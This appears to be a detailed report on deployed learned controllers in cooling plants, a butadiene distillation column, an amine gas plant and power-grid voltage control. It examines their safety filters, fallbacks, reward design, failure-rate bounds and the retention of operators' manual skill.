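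6. The building's management system runs its own safety checks on the action and can change it before passing it to the equipment.

The calculation has to finish within a minute, and the networks are retrained every night, so each day starts with a new model. The engineers used hand-written rules instead of the networks for one of the 12 parts, the number of chillers running, because a chiller must not switch on or off more than once every two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

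For an upper limit, the filter keeps a candidate only if:

average prediction + α × spread ≤ limit

The spread is the standard deviation of the ten networks' predictions, and the engineers set α to 1. As an invented example, suppose the supply water must stay at or below 44.5°F (6.9°C). If the networks predict an average of 44.0°F for one candidate, with a spread of 0.6°F, the sum is 44.6°F and the filter rejects it. A second candidate with an average prediction of 44.2°F and a spread of 0.2°F totals 44.4°F and passes, although its expected temperature is higher.

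A margin of one standard deviation is thin. Even if the prediction errors followed a bell curve with exactly that spread, a candidate that only just passed would break the limit about 16% of the time. The spread also measures only how much the ten networks disagree, and networks trained on the same records can all be wrong in the same way. Even if only one in a thousand of 100,000 candidates wrongly looked safe, the filter would pass 100 bad ones in a cycle. A search for the lowest energy use will also often favour candidates near a limit, because warmer water generally takes less energy to produce.

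### Which limits are certain to hold

BCOOLER can guarantee the 59 limits on actions because software checks each recommended action against them before sending it. If a chiller's setpoint must lie between 40°F and 52°F, no error in the networks can produce a recommendation of 53°F. BCOOLER cannot guarantee the 24 limits on measurements, because future measurements also depend on the weather, the building's occupants and the state of the equipment. Luo and colleagues designed the controller to satisfy these limits if its predictions are right, and they accepted a small amount of violation.

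Even a guaranteed limit restricts only the command sent to the equipment. A chiller with a setpoint of 44°F may still deliver warmer water if the building needs more cooling than the chiller can supply.

Writing down the limits was difficult. The facility managers could easily recognise a bad situation, but they had never had to list every one in mathematical form. Some limits conflicted, so no candidate could satisfy them all. Others stopped BCOOLER from taking actions that the old rules took routinely, and the team relaxed them. The team also found sensors in the plant data that used different units from the limits, so software could enforce a limit exactly as written and still enforce the wrong value. These are specification errors, like many of those in the British study of control-system incidents.

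One of BCOOLER's successes shows how much the limits depend on sensors. In one plant, a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor on the supply pipe, where the upper limit was 45°F. BCOOLER learned to set that chiller to 47°F, which brought the water to 45°F at the main sensor. Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement because the old rules would have overcooled the water, but it relies on the main sensor being the accurate one. If a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setpoint could push the water 2°F over the limit until BCOOLER adjusted. The team saw readings jump after a recalibration.

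The old rules ran the plant by default, and BCOOLER could take over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permissible action. Either the developers or Trane could also disable it by hand. Trane then had to flip the switch again before BCOOLER could resume.

### Models that ignored their own actions

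Luo and colleagues found that early versions of the networks often ignored the control actions completely, a serious fault that ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal. The old rules always responded to the same conditions in the same way, and many settings hardly changed in the historical records, so the networks could predict energy use well from the weather and the load alone.

Such a model is useless for choosing an action, because it predicts the same energy use for all of them. It also disables the safety filter, which passes or rejects every action together if they all have the same predicted temperature. The spread of the predictions might not reveal the problem, since ten networks that have learned the same shortcut can agree closely.

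The team caught the fault with tests modelled on software unit tests, which check individual pieces of a program. With the help of cooling experts and the plant's records, they listed a few dozen relationships that a good model should reproduce. For example, running two chillers takes more energy than running one at a load of 200 tons (a ton of cooling is about 3.5 kilowatts), but less at 800 tons. To test a model, they took a record with two chillers running, changed the number to one and left everything else the same. They then compared the change in the model's prediction with the change they expected, and found that the early models' predictions did not change at all.

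To fix this, the engineers gave the networks fewer inputs, so that the actions had more influence on the predictions, and split the networks into parts that each predicted related quantities. They also stopped training on data from the old rules, although they had about ten times as much of it as data from BCOOLER. They began deciding whether to deploy a new model mainly by its average result on the unit tests, and accepted that some models that did better on these tests had larger prediction errors on the records.

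These tests take little effort to run and would suit many other learned controllers. But they check only the relationships that someone thought to include, and each test changes one setting at a time. A model could pass them all and still be wrong about an unusual combination of settings.

### Two buildings on alternate days

Luo and colleagues ran live trials at two sites: a plant that cooled several buildings on a university campus, and one that served a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each trial lasted three months, with BCOOLER and Trane's rules in control on alternate days, so over any two weeks each controller ran once on every day of the week. The team discarded data from the first two hours after each handover, because the previous controller's actions still affected the plant. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

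BCOOLER used 9% less energy than Trane's rules at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane had tuned its rules before the trials, so the saving over an untuned plant might be larger. The trials are much stronger evidence than a comparison with past performance, although the organisations that built the system also measured the savings. Some of the savings came from BCOOLER often setting the cooling towers to supply colder water than the old rules did, which used more power in the towers but saved more in the chillers.

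The savings were largest in cool weather and at low load, and they grew during the trial. The team suggests three possible reasons for the growth: more training data, software fixes and autumn weather that left more room for improvement. They could not tell how much each engineering change had helped, because testing the system without each one would have taken too long.

BCOOLER broke the limits on measurements about as often as the old rule-based controller did. Some limits were too strict, and both controllers broke them until the team and Trane corrected the limits. This comparison is useful for small, common breaches, but it doesn't show how BCOOLER would behave in a severe one.

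### Direct control of server-room air

Data centres also control the air inside server rooms, where cooling units blow air past pipes of chilled water and into the aisles between the racks. In 2024, Zhan and colleagues tested a learned controller for these units in two rooms of a commercial Chinese data centre that hosts a large video-sharing website. It controlled the units directly, setting up to 22 fan speeds and valve openings every five minutes.

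The team trained the controller entirely on old records, about 20 months from one room and 15 from the other. Trial and error with live servers was too risky, and they considered server-room simulators too inaccurate. Training penalised actions that differed from those in the records, which discouraged the controller from trying things the data did not cover.

The method puts the temperature limit into the reward, whereas BCOOLER uses a filter. For each sensor in a cold aisle, the reward falls in proportion to ln(1 + e^(T − L)), where T is the temperature and L is the limit of 25°C. This penalty is 0.31 at one degree below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 1.31 at one degree above it. Training therefore discourages breaches but does not forbid them, and a large enough energy saving could outweigh the penalty. The system also averages each output with the previous four to prevent sudden jumps,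 so the equipment takes 20 minutes to respond fully to an abrupt change in the controller's output.

The data centre's operator, Global Data Solutions, first let the team control four units in each room, then six and finally all ten or eleven. The company helped fund the work, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper. The team reports more than 2,000 hours of operation without breaching any safety or operating limit, and savings of 14–21% compared with the units' usual PID controllers.

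That percentage covers only the air-cooling units, measured relative to the servers' energy use, and leaves out the chillers, pumps and towers that supply the cold water. In one room, the units' consumption fell from 6.0% of the servers' consumption to 4.9%, a saving equal to a little over 1% of the servers' electricity. Zhan and colleagues also compared the chilled-water supply before and after the controller took over, and found that the pump speed and water temperature barely changed. The controller therefore probably did not just shift energy use to another part of the plant.

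Some of the comparisons are short. The 21% figure comes from comparing one day of learned control in November with a few hours of PID control in May. A better test ran each controller for 14 consecutive days in June and July, using four units in one room. The learned controller used less energy at every level of server load, and both controllers kept the cold aisles below 25°C.

The team also built a test bed with 22 servers and a stricter limit of 22°C to try methods that were too risky for the real rooms. Two other learned controllers broke that limit in runs of only six hours, and one of them had also learned offline from old data. The clean record in the data centre is therefore evidence for the controller used there, not for offline learning in general.

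### Training in a simulator

Meta cools most of its data centres with outdoor air. In 2021 it started a pilot in one region that uses a learned controller to choose the airflow setpoint. Its engineers trained the controller in a simulator based on the physics of the building. Starting from recorded conditions, they simulated many airflow settings and used the ones with the best results to improve the policy. The simulator can also produce conditions that the plant has never experienced, as well as training data for a new data centre that has no records yet.

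The company reported in 2024 that the pilot had cut supply-fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4%, averaged over a couple of years and a range of weather. It also reported that temperatures had stayed within specification and that it was extending the method to its other data centres. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of fan speed, so slowing a fan by 7% saves about 20% of its power. This makes airflow an attractive target, but the 20% saving again applies to only one part of the cooling system.

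A saving in a simulated plant can be mistaken for a field result. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a saving of 4.09% for a "real-world data center cooling system", but the researchers measured it in a digital twin, a simulation calibrated with data from a real plant. The twin's error in predicting the plant's total cooling power averaged 1.86%, nearly half the size of the saving. Some of that error probably cancels out because both controllers ran in the same twin, but only a live trial could confirm the result.

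*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, a review from the same year, concludes that evidence from deployments has not kept up with the algorithms.

The review also warns that simplified assumptions about server load inflate simulated savings. Operators seem to have become more cautious. In industry surveys cited by Zhang and colleagues, the share of respondents who trusted AI to make operating decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024.

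### Energy savings and rare failures

An energy saving shows up in every hour of operation, so a few months of alternating days can measure it fairly well, but a dangerous failure may not happen at all in that time. Even if one unchanged controller had run for all 2,000 hours in the Chinese data centre, the rule of three would exclude only failure rates above about one a month. The hours were actually split across two rooms and several stages of the rollout, and the main comparisons with every unit under learned control lasted 24 hours in one room and 55 in the other.

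BCOOLER's record is also hard to interpret, because its networks changed every day and the three months of results came from dozens of slightly different models. The results are evidence about the procedure of retraining, testing and filtering, but a bad batch of data could still produce a worse model the next day.

The trials also included few of the conditions in which a cooling failure would matter most. Luo and colleagues ran theirs between the warm and cool seasons and argued that the varied weather made the results more likely to hold all year. That argument is reasonable for average energy use but less convincing for a heatwave with one chiller out of service, when the plant has little spare capacity to correct a mistake.

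The daily alternation tested part of the backup by switching control between BCOOLER and the old rules dozens of times at each site. This gave the staff good evidence that the old rules still worked and that a planned handover was safe. An emergency handover is harder, because the plant may already be outside its limits when the old rules take over.

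## A distillation column and a gas plant: staged handover to direct control

The cooling plants of Google and Trane kept their old automatic rules as a backup, but a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, had no such rules for the job it gave to a learned controller, because operators had been doing that job by hand. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, supplied the controller, which directly sets two valves on a distillation column. The chemical company JSR owned the plant until April 2022, when it sold the business to the oil group ENEOS and the business became ENEOS Materials.

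### Two valves and three goals

The column purifies butadiene, a flammable gas used to make synthetic rubber. Heat turns part of a hydrocarbon mixture into vapour, which rises through the column while the rest runs down as liquid. The substances that boil at lower temperatures collect at the top. Butadiene has a similar boiling point to other substances in the mixture, so fluctuations in the heat supply or the liquid level can spoil the product. The heat comes partly from steam and partly from waste heat. Operators wanted to keep the liquid level steady and the butadiene pure while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam.

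To balance these goals, they adjusted the two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a trade-press article sponsored by Yokogawa. Rain or snow could suddenly cool the column, forcing them to intervene more often.

A PID loop suits a single measurement with a single target, but here moving a valve to save steam could upset the level, and "as much waste heat as possible" is not a fixed target. Advanced process control (APC) can handle several goals at once because it uses a mathematical model of the process to choose setpoints for the PID loops below it. But Yokogawa (2022) says that APC works poorly with rapid vaporisation and large changes in raw materials, and the plant's staff had tried and failed to automate the valves with it. Neither company has published a comparison with a newly designed APC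 system on this column. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the learned controller outperformed the operators, but not that it was the only method that could have.

Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, told Yokogawa's 2026 user conference that the company did not want to replace PID or APC where they already worked well. This was also sensible for safety, since it left the plant's better-understood loops unchanged.

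### How the algorithm learns from few trials

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the controller's algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018. It is a form of reinforcement learning that uses the three techniques in its name to reduce the number of trials it needs. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) describes a closely related algorithm with the same structure.

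"Factorial" means that the algorithm splits one large choice into several small ones. Five valves with ten possible positions each have 100,000 combinations, but if the algorithm considers each valve separately, it has only 50 positions to learn about. With two valves, the number falls only from 100 to 20. Considering the valves separately can make the algorithm miss a combination that works only when both valves move together.

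A kernel is a function that scores how similar two states of the plant are. If opening a valve worked well at a level of 50% and an outdoor temperature of 12°C, the algorithm predicts, without trying it, that it will work almost as well at 51% and 11°C. These predictions are least reliable where the plant's behaviour changes sharply between two similar states, for example when a liquid starts to boil.

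Dynamic policy programming limits how far each update can move the policy. In simplified form:

new probability of an action ∝ old probability × e^(η × estimated value)

The constant η sets the size of the step. Suppose the policy is equally likely to open or close a valve, and opening it looks one unit better after a few trials. With η = 0.5, the odds of opening rise from 1:1 to e^0.5:1, or about 1.65:1, so the probability goes from 50% to 62%. An algorithm that always switched to the best-looking action would go straight to 100%, so a few lucky trials could make it choose a bad action every time.

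Yokogawa tried FKDPP on a training rig in 2019. Water flowed through three connected tanks, and the algorithm had to control the level in the lowest one while a device disturbed the flow at random. A test on a simulation of a whole chemical plant followed in 2020. At Yokkaichi the algorithm again learned in a simulator rather than on the column, so needing few trials mainly saved engineering time and did not make the column safer.

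The reward probably affects safety more than the number of trials does. In Yokogawa (2023), Takamitsu Matsubara, who worked on FKDPP at the Nara institute, calls reward design the key to reinforcement learning. For this column, the reward has to fall when the level strays or the product misses its specification, and rise as waste heat replaces steam. The relative weights of these terms determine how much level error the controller will accept to save steam. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) calls hard constraints, which a controller must never violate, a major challenge for reinforcement learning in process control. As with the temperature penalty in the Chinese server rooms, a large enough saving can outweigh a breach, so engineers usually need to enforce the important limits outside the policy.

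### From the simulator to the valves

The project began in August 2020, and about 17 months passed before the controller moved a valve on its own. Yokogawa first built a simulator of the plant, in which FKDPP learned its policy. Yokogawa wrote in 2022 that it built the simulator from design information, while Control Global mentions actual plant data. The engineers may well have used both. Operating data reflect dirty heat exchangers and worn valves, which design information leaves out because it describes the column as new.

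The team then replayed past operating data through the controller to check whether its commands were stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. A replay can reveal a strange command but not how the plant would have reacted to it, because the old records cover only the plant's responses to the operators.

Next, the controller received live measurements, and experienced operators judged its instructions. If the engineers could not explain its behaviour, or if the energy saving was unclear, they returned the controller to training. Requiring an explanation helps catch a policy that exploits an error in the simulator, but it may also lead engineers to reject good ideas that nobody at the plant has had before.

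For the next six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's distributed control system. This was the first time the controller's choices affected its own later inputs on the real column. If the operators entered new settings every 15 minutes, they reviewed about 17,500 recommendations. The companies' accounts do not say how many they rejected. That number would be useful because each rejection reflects either a fault that the earlier checks missed or the controller's departure from normal practice.

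Manual entry also meant that the six months of review only partly tested direct control. Rejected recommendations never reached the column, and accepted ones reached it a little late. Staff interviewed in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* point out that a person cannot work two valves at the same time, whereas FKDPP can.

Direct control began on 17 January 2022. Rule-based limits constrained the controller's commands, and the plant's alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed active. Operators could stop the controller at any time, and the companies had planned in advance how to respond if it malfunctioned. During the trial, one staff member received several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. This suggests that six months of recommendations had not shown the operators everything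 the AI might do.

Limiting a valve's position protects less than limiting a setpoint, because with direct valve control, no PID loop holds the level. If engineers restrict the example tank's valve to between 30% and 60% open, the tank can still overflow when the pump delivers more than the valve can release at 60%. Something else has to monitor the level and act on it.

### The results and who measured them

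According to Control Global, the controller ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. The 2022 announcement was slightly more guarded: "basically, no human intervention was required". The trial covered only part of one winter, but it resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C over the following year. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Sakura reported in 2026 that it had been in routine use for more than four years without any model-related problems.

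The companies also report that it cut steam use by 40% compared with manual control. A footnote in Yokogawa's 2023 announcement defines the baseline as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the percentage may not apply to all of the column's steam use, let alone the plant's. The announcement gives neither the quantity of steam nor the dates of the comparison. Differences in weather, feedstock or output could have affected the figure, though they are unlikely to account for all of a 40% drop. Alternating between the two methods, as in the trial at Trane's sites, would have produced a much more reliable estimate.

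Nobody outside the companies appears to have published measurements from the column. Trade magazines mostly repeat the announcements, and European Rubber Journal's *ENEOS Materials* attributes the claims to the two firms. The closest thing to outside scrutiny is an industry prize, the 2025 Vaaler Award, which FKDPP won. According to Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes*, a panel of experienced engineers judged the entries on their significance, novelty and breadth of application. These criteria do not require anyone to independently measure the column's steam use.

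The division of work provided some internal scrutiny. Yokogawa built the controller, while JSR evaluated its safety and decided what protection the plant needed. JSR would have suffered from an accident, so it had a strong reason to look for faults. But it also had a stake in the project's success, and Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry was subsidising the trial.

### What four years without a failure can show

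One of the plant's staff put the controller's reliability at 100%. A record without failures can't prove that, but the rule of three gives the highest plausible failure rate. The table also shows the effect of an independent shutdown system that fails on one demand in 150, as in the IEC's pressure-vessel example.

| Running time without a dangerous failure | 95% upper bound on the controller's failure rate | Failures that also get past the shutdown system |
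|---|---|---|
| 840 hours (the first trial) | 3.6 per 1,000 hours, or one every 12 days | One every 4.8 years |
| 35,000 hours (four years) | 8.6 per 100,000 hours, or one every 16 months | One every 200 years |
| 300,000 hours (34 years) | 1 per 100,000 hours, the edge of SIL 1 | One every 1,700 years |

Four years of operation is an impressive record for a learned controller, but the upper bound on its failure rate is still more than eight times too high for even the weakest safety integrity level. The true rate may be far lower, but showing by this method that it meets that level would take about another 30 years of operation.

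The 35,000 hours also overstate the controller's running time because they include maintenance shutdowns. Sakura's phrase "without model-related problems" leaves open what the company counts as a problem, including whether it counts cases in which an interlock stopped a bad action.

The companies' accounts differ on whether a single model produced this record. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same model could remain in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown, and Matsubara took this as a sign of the model's robustness. But in the interviews, staff described a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the shutdown. Perhaps the announcement refers to the general design, or to a later shutdown. If the version did change in April 2022, the 840 hours and the later years are records of two different versions. At the time of the interviews, the staff were also working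 on another model, to hold the level within about 2% of its target instead of 5%. If that model has since replaced the old one, its record began only when it took over.

Most of the safety argument must therefore rest on the independent layers, as the right-hand column of the table shows. Sakura said at the conference that the AI model "was never the only safety barrier". An interlock that acts on a high liquid level responds the same way whether a person, a PID loop or a neural network caused the rise, so engineers can test the interlock without understanding FKDPP.

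This argument holds only if the shutdown system has its own sensors, so that a stuck gauge like the one at Buncefield cannot disable both it and the controller. The engineers would also need to repeat at least part of the plant's hazard analysis, because a controller that moves valves in unfamiliar ways may create hazards that the original analysis did not cover.

The controller must also not trigger the layers too often. The calculation in the table assumes one demand on the shutdown system for each dangerous failure of the controller, but a controller that saves steam by operating close to a limit could trigger that system far more often than the operators did. Plants normally record alarms and shutdowns, so comparing their frequency under manual and learned control would be informative within months, long before accident counts could reveal much.

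### Several controllers at a gas plant

On 29 October 2025, Yokogawa announced a larger deployment at the Fadhili gas plant of the Saudi oil company Aramco. Raw natural gas often contains carbon dioxide and highly toxic hydrogen sulphide. An amine solution absorbs both gases, and steam then drives them out so the plant can reuse the solution. Circulating less amine saves steam and pumping power, but circulating too little leaves acid gases in the product. Several coordinated FKDPP controllers, which the companies call agents, now run this process directly.

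The release process resembled the one at Yokkaichi. Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator, evaluated them and connected them to the plant's existing control system, which includes safety functions. It introduced them in three phases, each covering more of the process, according to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents*. The announcement does not mention a period in which operators entered the agents' recommendations by hand.

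Handing over control in phases makes it easier to trace a problem to the part that has just changed. But agents also affect one another. Suppose one agent controls the flow of amine and another controls the steam that cleans it. If the first reduces the flow, the second needs less steam, and if the second cleans the amine less thoroughly, the first needs more flow. Each agent could work well while a human operator handles the other control, yet the flow and steam could swing back and forth when both agents run together. Engineers therefore have to repeat some earlier tests whenever they add an agent, because it changes the conditions in which the existing agents work.

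The companies reported that the plant used 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, with far fewer manual interventions. They called these results initial and said a detailed evaluation was under way. The announcement gives no measurement period and does not define the baseline. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025) repeats the figures but adds no independent measurements.

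More than a year later, no detailed evaluation seems to have appeared. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) still described the savings as first measurements in late November. This is weak evidence, because AI agents wrote the article without human review and may have repeated the original announcement. For now, Fadhili shows that a large operator was willing to give several learned controllers direct control of a hazardous process, but it provides little evidence of how safe or efficient they are.

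### From a project to a standard function

Other plants can now get the technology without a special project. AI control has been a standard function of CENTUM, Yokogawa's main plant control system, since 19 November 2026, according to Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). Le Fil IA reports that the company has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems. The learned policy now runs in the same field controller as the ordinary loops, and operators follow it on their usual screens, much as they would a PID loop.

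The trial at Yokkaichi used separate interface software, so the policy probably ran on a different computer from the field controller. Moving the policy into the controller removes a connection that could fail, but the policy then shares hardware with the PID loops and any interlocks that run there, so a single fault could disable all of them. A separate safety-instrumented system would still work, so its independence matters more after the move.

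Each customer has to evaluate its own model before using it. The product does not require a plant to spend six months entering recommendations by hand, and a manager who has read about four trouble-free years may be tempted to skip that step. The Yokkaichi record covers only one policy on one column. A policy for another column comes from a different simulator and involves different valves and hazards, so most of the evidence for it has to be new.

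### Can the staff still run the plant by hand?

The staff at Yokkaichi said that if anything went wrong, they could stop the AI and return to normal operation, which for these two valves meant having an experienced person adjust them every 15 minutes. The backup therefore depends on a human skill that can fade without practice. Before 2022, an operator would have made about 32 rounds of adjustments in an eight-hour shift, but an operator who joined the plant later may have made very few.

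Yokogawa listed as a safety benefit that the plant no longer needs highly experienced operators to control the valves around the clock. That is partly right, since tired people make mistakes. But JSR's head of production technology also gave the ageing of experienced staff and a lack of replacements as a reason for the project. As those people retire, the plant may lose the ability to run without the controller. Pilots who mostly supervise an autopilot can become worse at flying by hand. The same plausibly happens to plant operators, although there seem to be no good measurements of it for learned controllers in chemical plants.

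Lost operator skill is arguably less worrying at this column, because it threatens production much more than safety. Operators who take over in an emergency don't have to match the controller's steam savings, only to hold the level within safe limits. If they can't hold it there, the safety systems can shut the column down without any skill on their part. The staff also say they have learned new techniques by watching FKDPP.

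That reply works better for a rubber plant than for a gas or power supply, where an outage can itself endanger people. It also assumes that operators will stop a misbehaving controller promptly, but several operators at Yokkaichi phoned to ask for permission first, even though they had the means to stop the AI. Operators who doubt their ability to run the column by hand, or who expect trouble for causing a shutdown, have even more reason to wait.

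One proposal would require a plant to demonstrate that it can operate manually, for example by running for 72 hours without AI. The plant would list in advance the triggers for switching to manual control, such as a failed sensor, oscillating valves, a measurement close to a shutdown limit or an operator's suspicion that something is wrong. The console operator would have the authority to switch without calling anyone. The plant would set a target, perhaps 30 minutes, for reaching stable manual control, and record how long each crew took. After a real failure, the AI would return first as an adviser, and regain control only once engineers had found the cause.

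The obvious objection to a live drill is its cost. If manual control uses 100 units of steam an hour and the learned controller uses 60, a 72-hour drill uses 2,880 extra units, which adds about 0.5% to a year's steam use. A plant can afford that once a year, but monthly drills would add more than 6%. Operator mistakes may cost more than the steam, since operators who are out of practice could spoil a batch of product or cause a shutdown. Managers have some reason to resist a live drill because it deliberately exposes the plant to the weakness it is meant to detect.

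Practising on a simulator avoids most of this expense, and Yokkaichi already has the simulator used to train FKDPP. Operators could use it to rehearse sensor failures that nobody would want to cause on the real column. But any error in the simulator would mislead both the operators and the controller. A reasonable compromise might be frequent simulator practice and a short live drill once or twice a year, with a full crew present and the learned controller ready to resume. The right number of drills probably differs a great deal between a column that can safely stop and a gas plant that supplies a city, and little has been published on the value of an extra drill in either case.

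Live drills could also help with the missing evidence on energy use. If ENEOS Materials ran the column by hand for a few scheduled days each season and metered the steam, it would keep its operators in practice and get an up-to-date baseline for the 40% saving. The baseline would be fair only if the operators were still good at running the column by hand, so the company would also have to check how well they controlled the level.

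## Voltage control on the power grid: what simulation can and cannot show

The column at Yokkaichi can shut down if its learned controller fails, but a power grid has to keep running, and one bad action could black out a city. Researchers therefore train and test learned grid controllers almost entirely in simulators. A simulator can produce more emergencies in an afternoon than a real grid has in decades, but it can differ from the real grid in ways researchers don't notice.

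### Keeping voltages within limits

Manufacturers design electrical equipment for a particular voltage. Voltage that is much too high can damage insulation, while voltage that is much too low can make motors overheat and part of the network collapse. Engineers usually state voltages "per unit", as a fraction of the nominal value. A band of 0.97 to 1.07 on a 220-kilovolt network is about 213 to 235 kilovolts.

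Voltages shift all day as demand, wind and sunshine change. They depend heavily on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Operators can change a generator's voltage setpoint, adjust a transformer, or switch on a capacitor to supply reactive power or a reactor to absorb it. Each action also affects neighbouring parts of the network.

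Much of voltage control is already automatic. *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) describes three levels of conventional control. Regulators at the generators respond within seconds, zone controllers within minutes, and a network-wide program updates the zones' targets every 15 minutes to several hours. A learned controller that chooses generator setpoints is supervisory, because the regulators still make the fast adjustments.

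Human operators handle what the automatic systems can't. Engineers simulate the worst conditions they expect and list responses in tables for the operators to use. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) says these responses can be too cautious or too risky because future conditions are hard to predict.

The grid must also satisfy the N-1 rule, which requires it to stay within its limits after losing any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. A voltage setting can be fine now and still break the rule if the failure of one line would push a town's voltage too low, and a controller that uses only present voltages can't detect this.

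### Why nobody trains on a live grid

A reinforcement learning system has to make mistakes in order to learn. The 2019 paper introduced Grid Mind, a voltage controller that a California research institute developed with funding from State Grid, China's largest grid company. The team trained it on a standard test network with 14 buses (the points where lines, generators and loads connect), and generated 10,000 operating conditions by varying each load between 80% and 120% of its normal value. Grid Mind chose voltage setpoints for five generators, and a power-flow program gave it feedback by calculating the resulting voltages and flows.

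The controller did badly for the first few hundred conditions. On the eighth, it needed two attempts to bring all the voltages within limits, but by the 5,000th it could fix six violations with one action. The team then tested a trained version on 10,000 new conditions, each with a line out of service, and left a 0.1% chance that the controller would act at random. One such action caused a visible drop in performance, which took the controller several more steps to correct. This was harmless in a simulator, but few operators would accept a deliberately random action on a live grid.

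Live training would also be a poor way to learn about emergencies, because a given line may fail at peak demand only once in many years. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that training in real environments is rare and mostly limited to low-risk settings such as buildings.

### The prototype in Jiangsu

*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reports that the same institute installed a prototype in the control centre of State Grid's company in Jiangsu province in November 2019. The published results cover the city of Zhangjiagang, which has 45 substations, about 100 transmission lines and five power plants with 12 generators. Every five minutes, the prototype received a snapshot of the network from the energy management system, the software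 that operators use to monitor and run the grid, and calculated new voltage setpoints for the generators in less than 20 milliseconds.

The prototype used soft actor-critic, a form of reinforcement learning that maximises:

expected sum of (reward + α × entropy)

Entropy measures how varied the policy's choices are, and α sets the weight of the entropy bonus. The bonus encourages the policy to keep trying different actions during training instead of settling too early on one that looks good. The reward favoured lower transmission losses and penalised overloaded lines and voltages outside 0.97 to 1.07.

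Diao and colleagues collected 7,249 snapshots between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020, about 25 days' worth at one every five minutes. They report that the prototype gave valid controls in 99.41% of cases and cut transmission losses by 3.6% on average. In the 1,019 snapshots with a voltage violation, it fully corrected the violation in 1,014 and reduced it in the other five.

These are good results for a research prototype, but 0.59% of 7,249 is about 43 cases without a valid control. At 288 decisions a day, that rate means one or two such cases a day for a single city. At most five of the 43 can be uncorrected voltage violations, and the paper doesn't explain the rest.

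Another likely flaw is that the test set overlapped with the training set. The team made extra copies of the snapshots, shuffled them, and put 80% into the training set and 20% into the test set. If they split the data after copying it, as the description suggests, most of the test snapshots were also in the training set. Even without the copies, nearly every test snapshot would have had a close match from five minutes earlier. Training on December and testing on January would have been fairer. The paper reports the 99.41% for real-time use, where each snapshot would have been new, so the overlap may not affect that figure.

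Like the temperature penalty in the Chinese server rooms, the reward formula can favor breaking a limit. As printed, it deducts about 0.00001 points when one bus is at 1.08, just above the limit, but 100 points when all voltages are within limits and losses have risen by 2%. If correcting a voltage required that much extra loss, the controller would score better by leaving the voltage too high. The results suggest that this conflict was rare in Zhangjiagang, but it could be common on another network.

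### Did it control the grid?

The prototype probably did not adjust the generators itself. One sentence in the paper reads as if it did, but the conclusion calls the results "numerical simulations" in a real-time operational environment. Diao and colleagues also mention a separate pilot project, then under way, to let learned controllers switch capacitors and reactors automatically in a small zone. Most likely, the prototype received live data and a power-flow program calculated what its actions would have done. If so, the 3.6% saving was also calculated, relative to the settings actually in force.

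Running a controller on live data in this way shows whether the data arrive on time and whether the controller can handle real operating conditions. It doesn't show how the equipment responds, as the six months of typed-in recommendations at Yokkaichi did.

Later papers have not settled the matter. *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, December 2020) reported problems with reinforcement learning for voltage control and proposed training a neural network to imitate good actions instead. The 2025 paper on soft actor-critic describes similar software in the control centre of an unnamed province in East China. Its voltage controller fixed every violation in the test snapshots within two steps, and a version also designed to reduce losses cut them by about 1%. Another controller, for overloaded lines, used 51,891 snapshots from January to July 2020.

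According to that paper, the learned actions supplemented the province's existing automatic voltage control, and a power-flow program should check each action before anyone carries it out. But the training and the performance checks both used D5000, a commercial control-centre package. The paper reports no count of actions applied to the grid and no voltages measured afterwards. Su and colleagues list real deployments of reinforcement learning in gas turbines, building cooling and coal-fired plants, but none in grid voltage control.

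### Wrong models and missing lines

A controller that learns from an inaccurate model may fail on the real grid. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* by training controllers on deliberately faulty models and then running them on accurate ones. Despite the title, all the tests were simulations. They were also not fully independent, because Di Shi had co-written the Grid Mind and Jiangsu papers, and ISO New England, which runs the grid in six US states, helped fund the work and supplied several of the researchers.

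| Network | Size | What the team tested |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test system | 14 buses, 20 lines | Errors in the model |
| Synthetic Illinois system | 200 buses, 49 generators | Errors in the model, loss of the ten most heavily loaded lines |
| ISO New England's detailed model | About 21,000 buses, reduced to about 1,200 | 20 selected outages of one or two elements, then 10 new ones |

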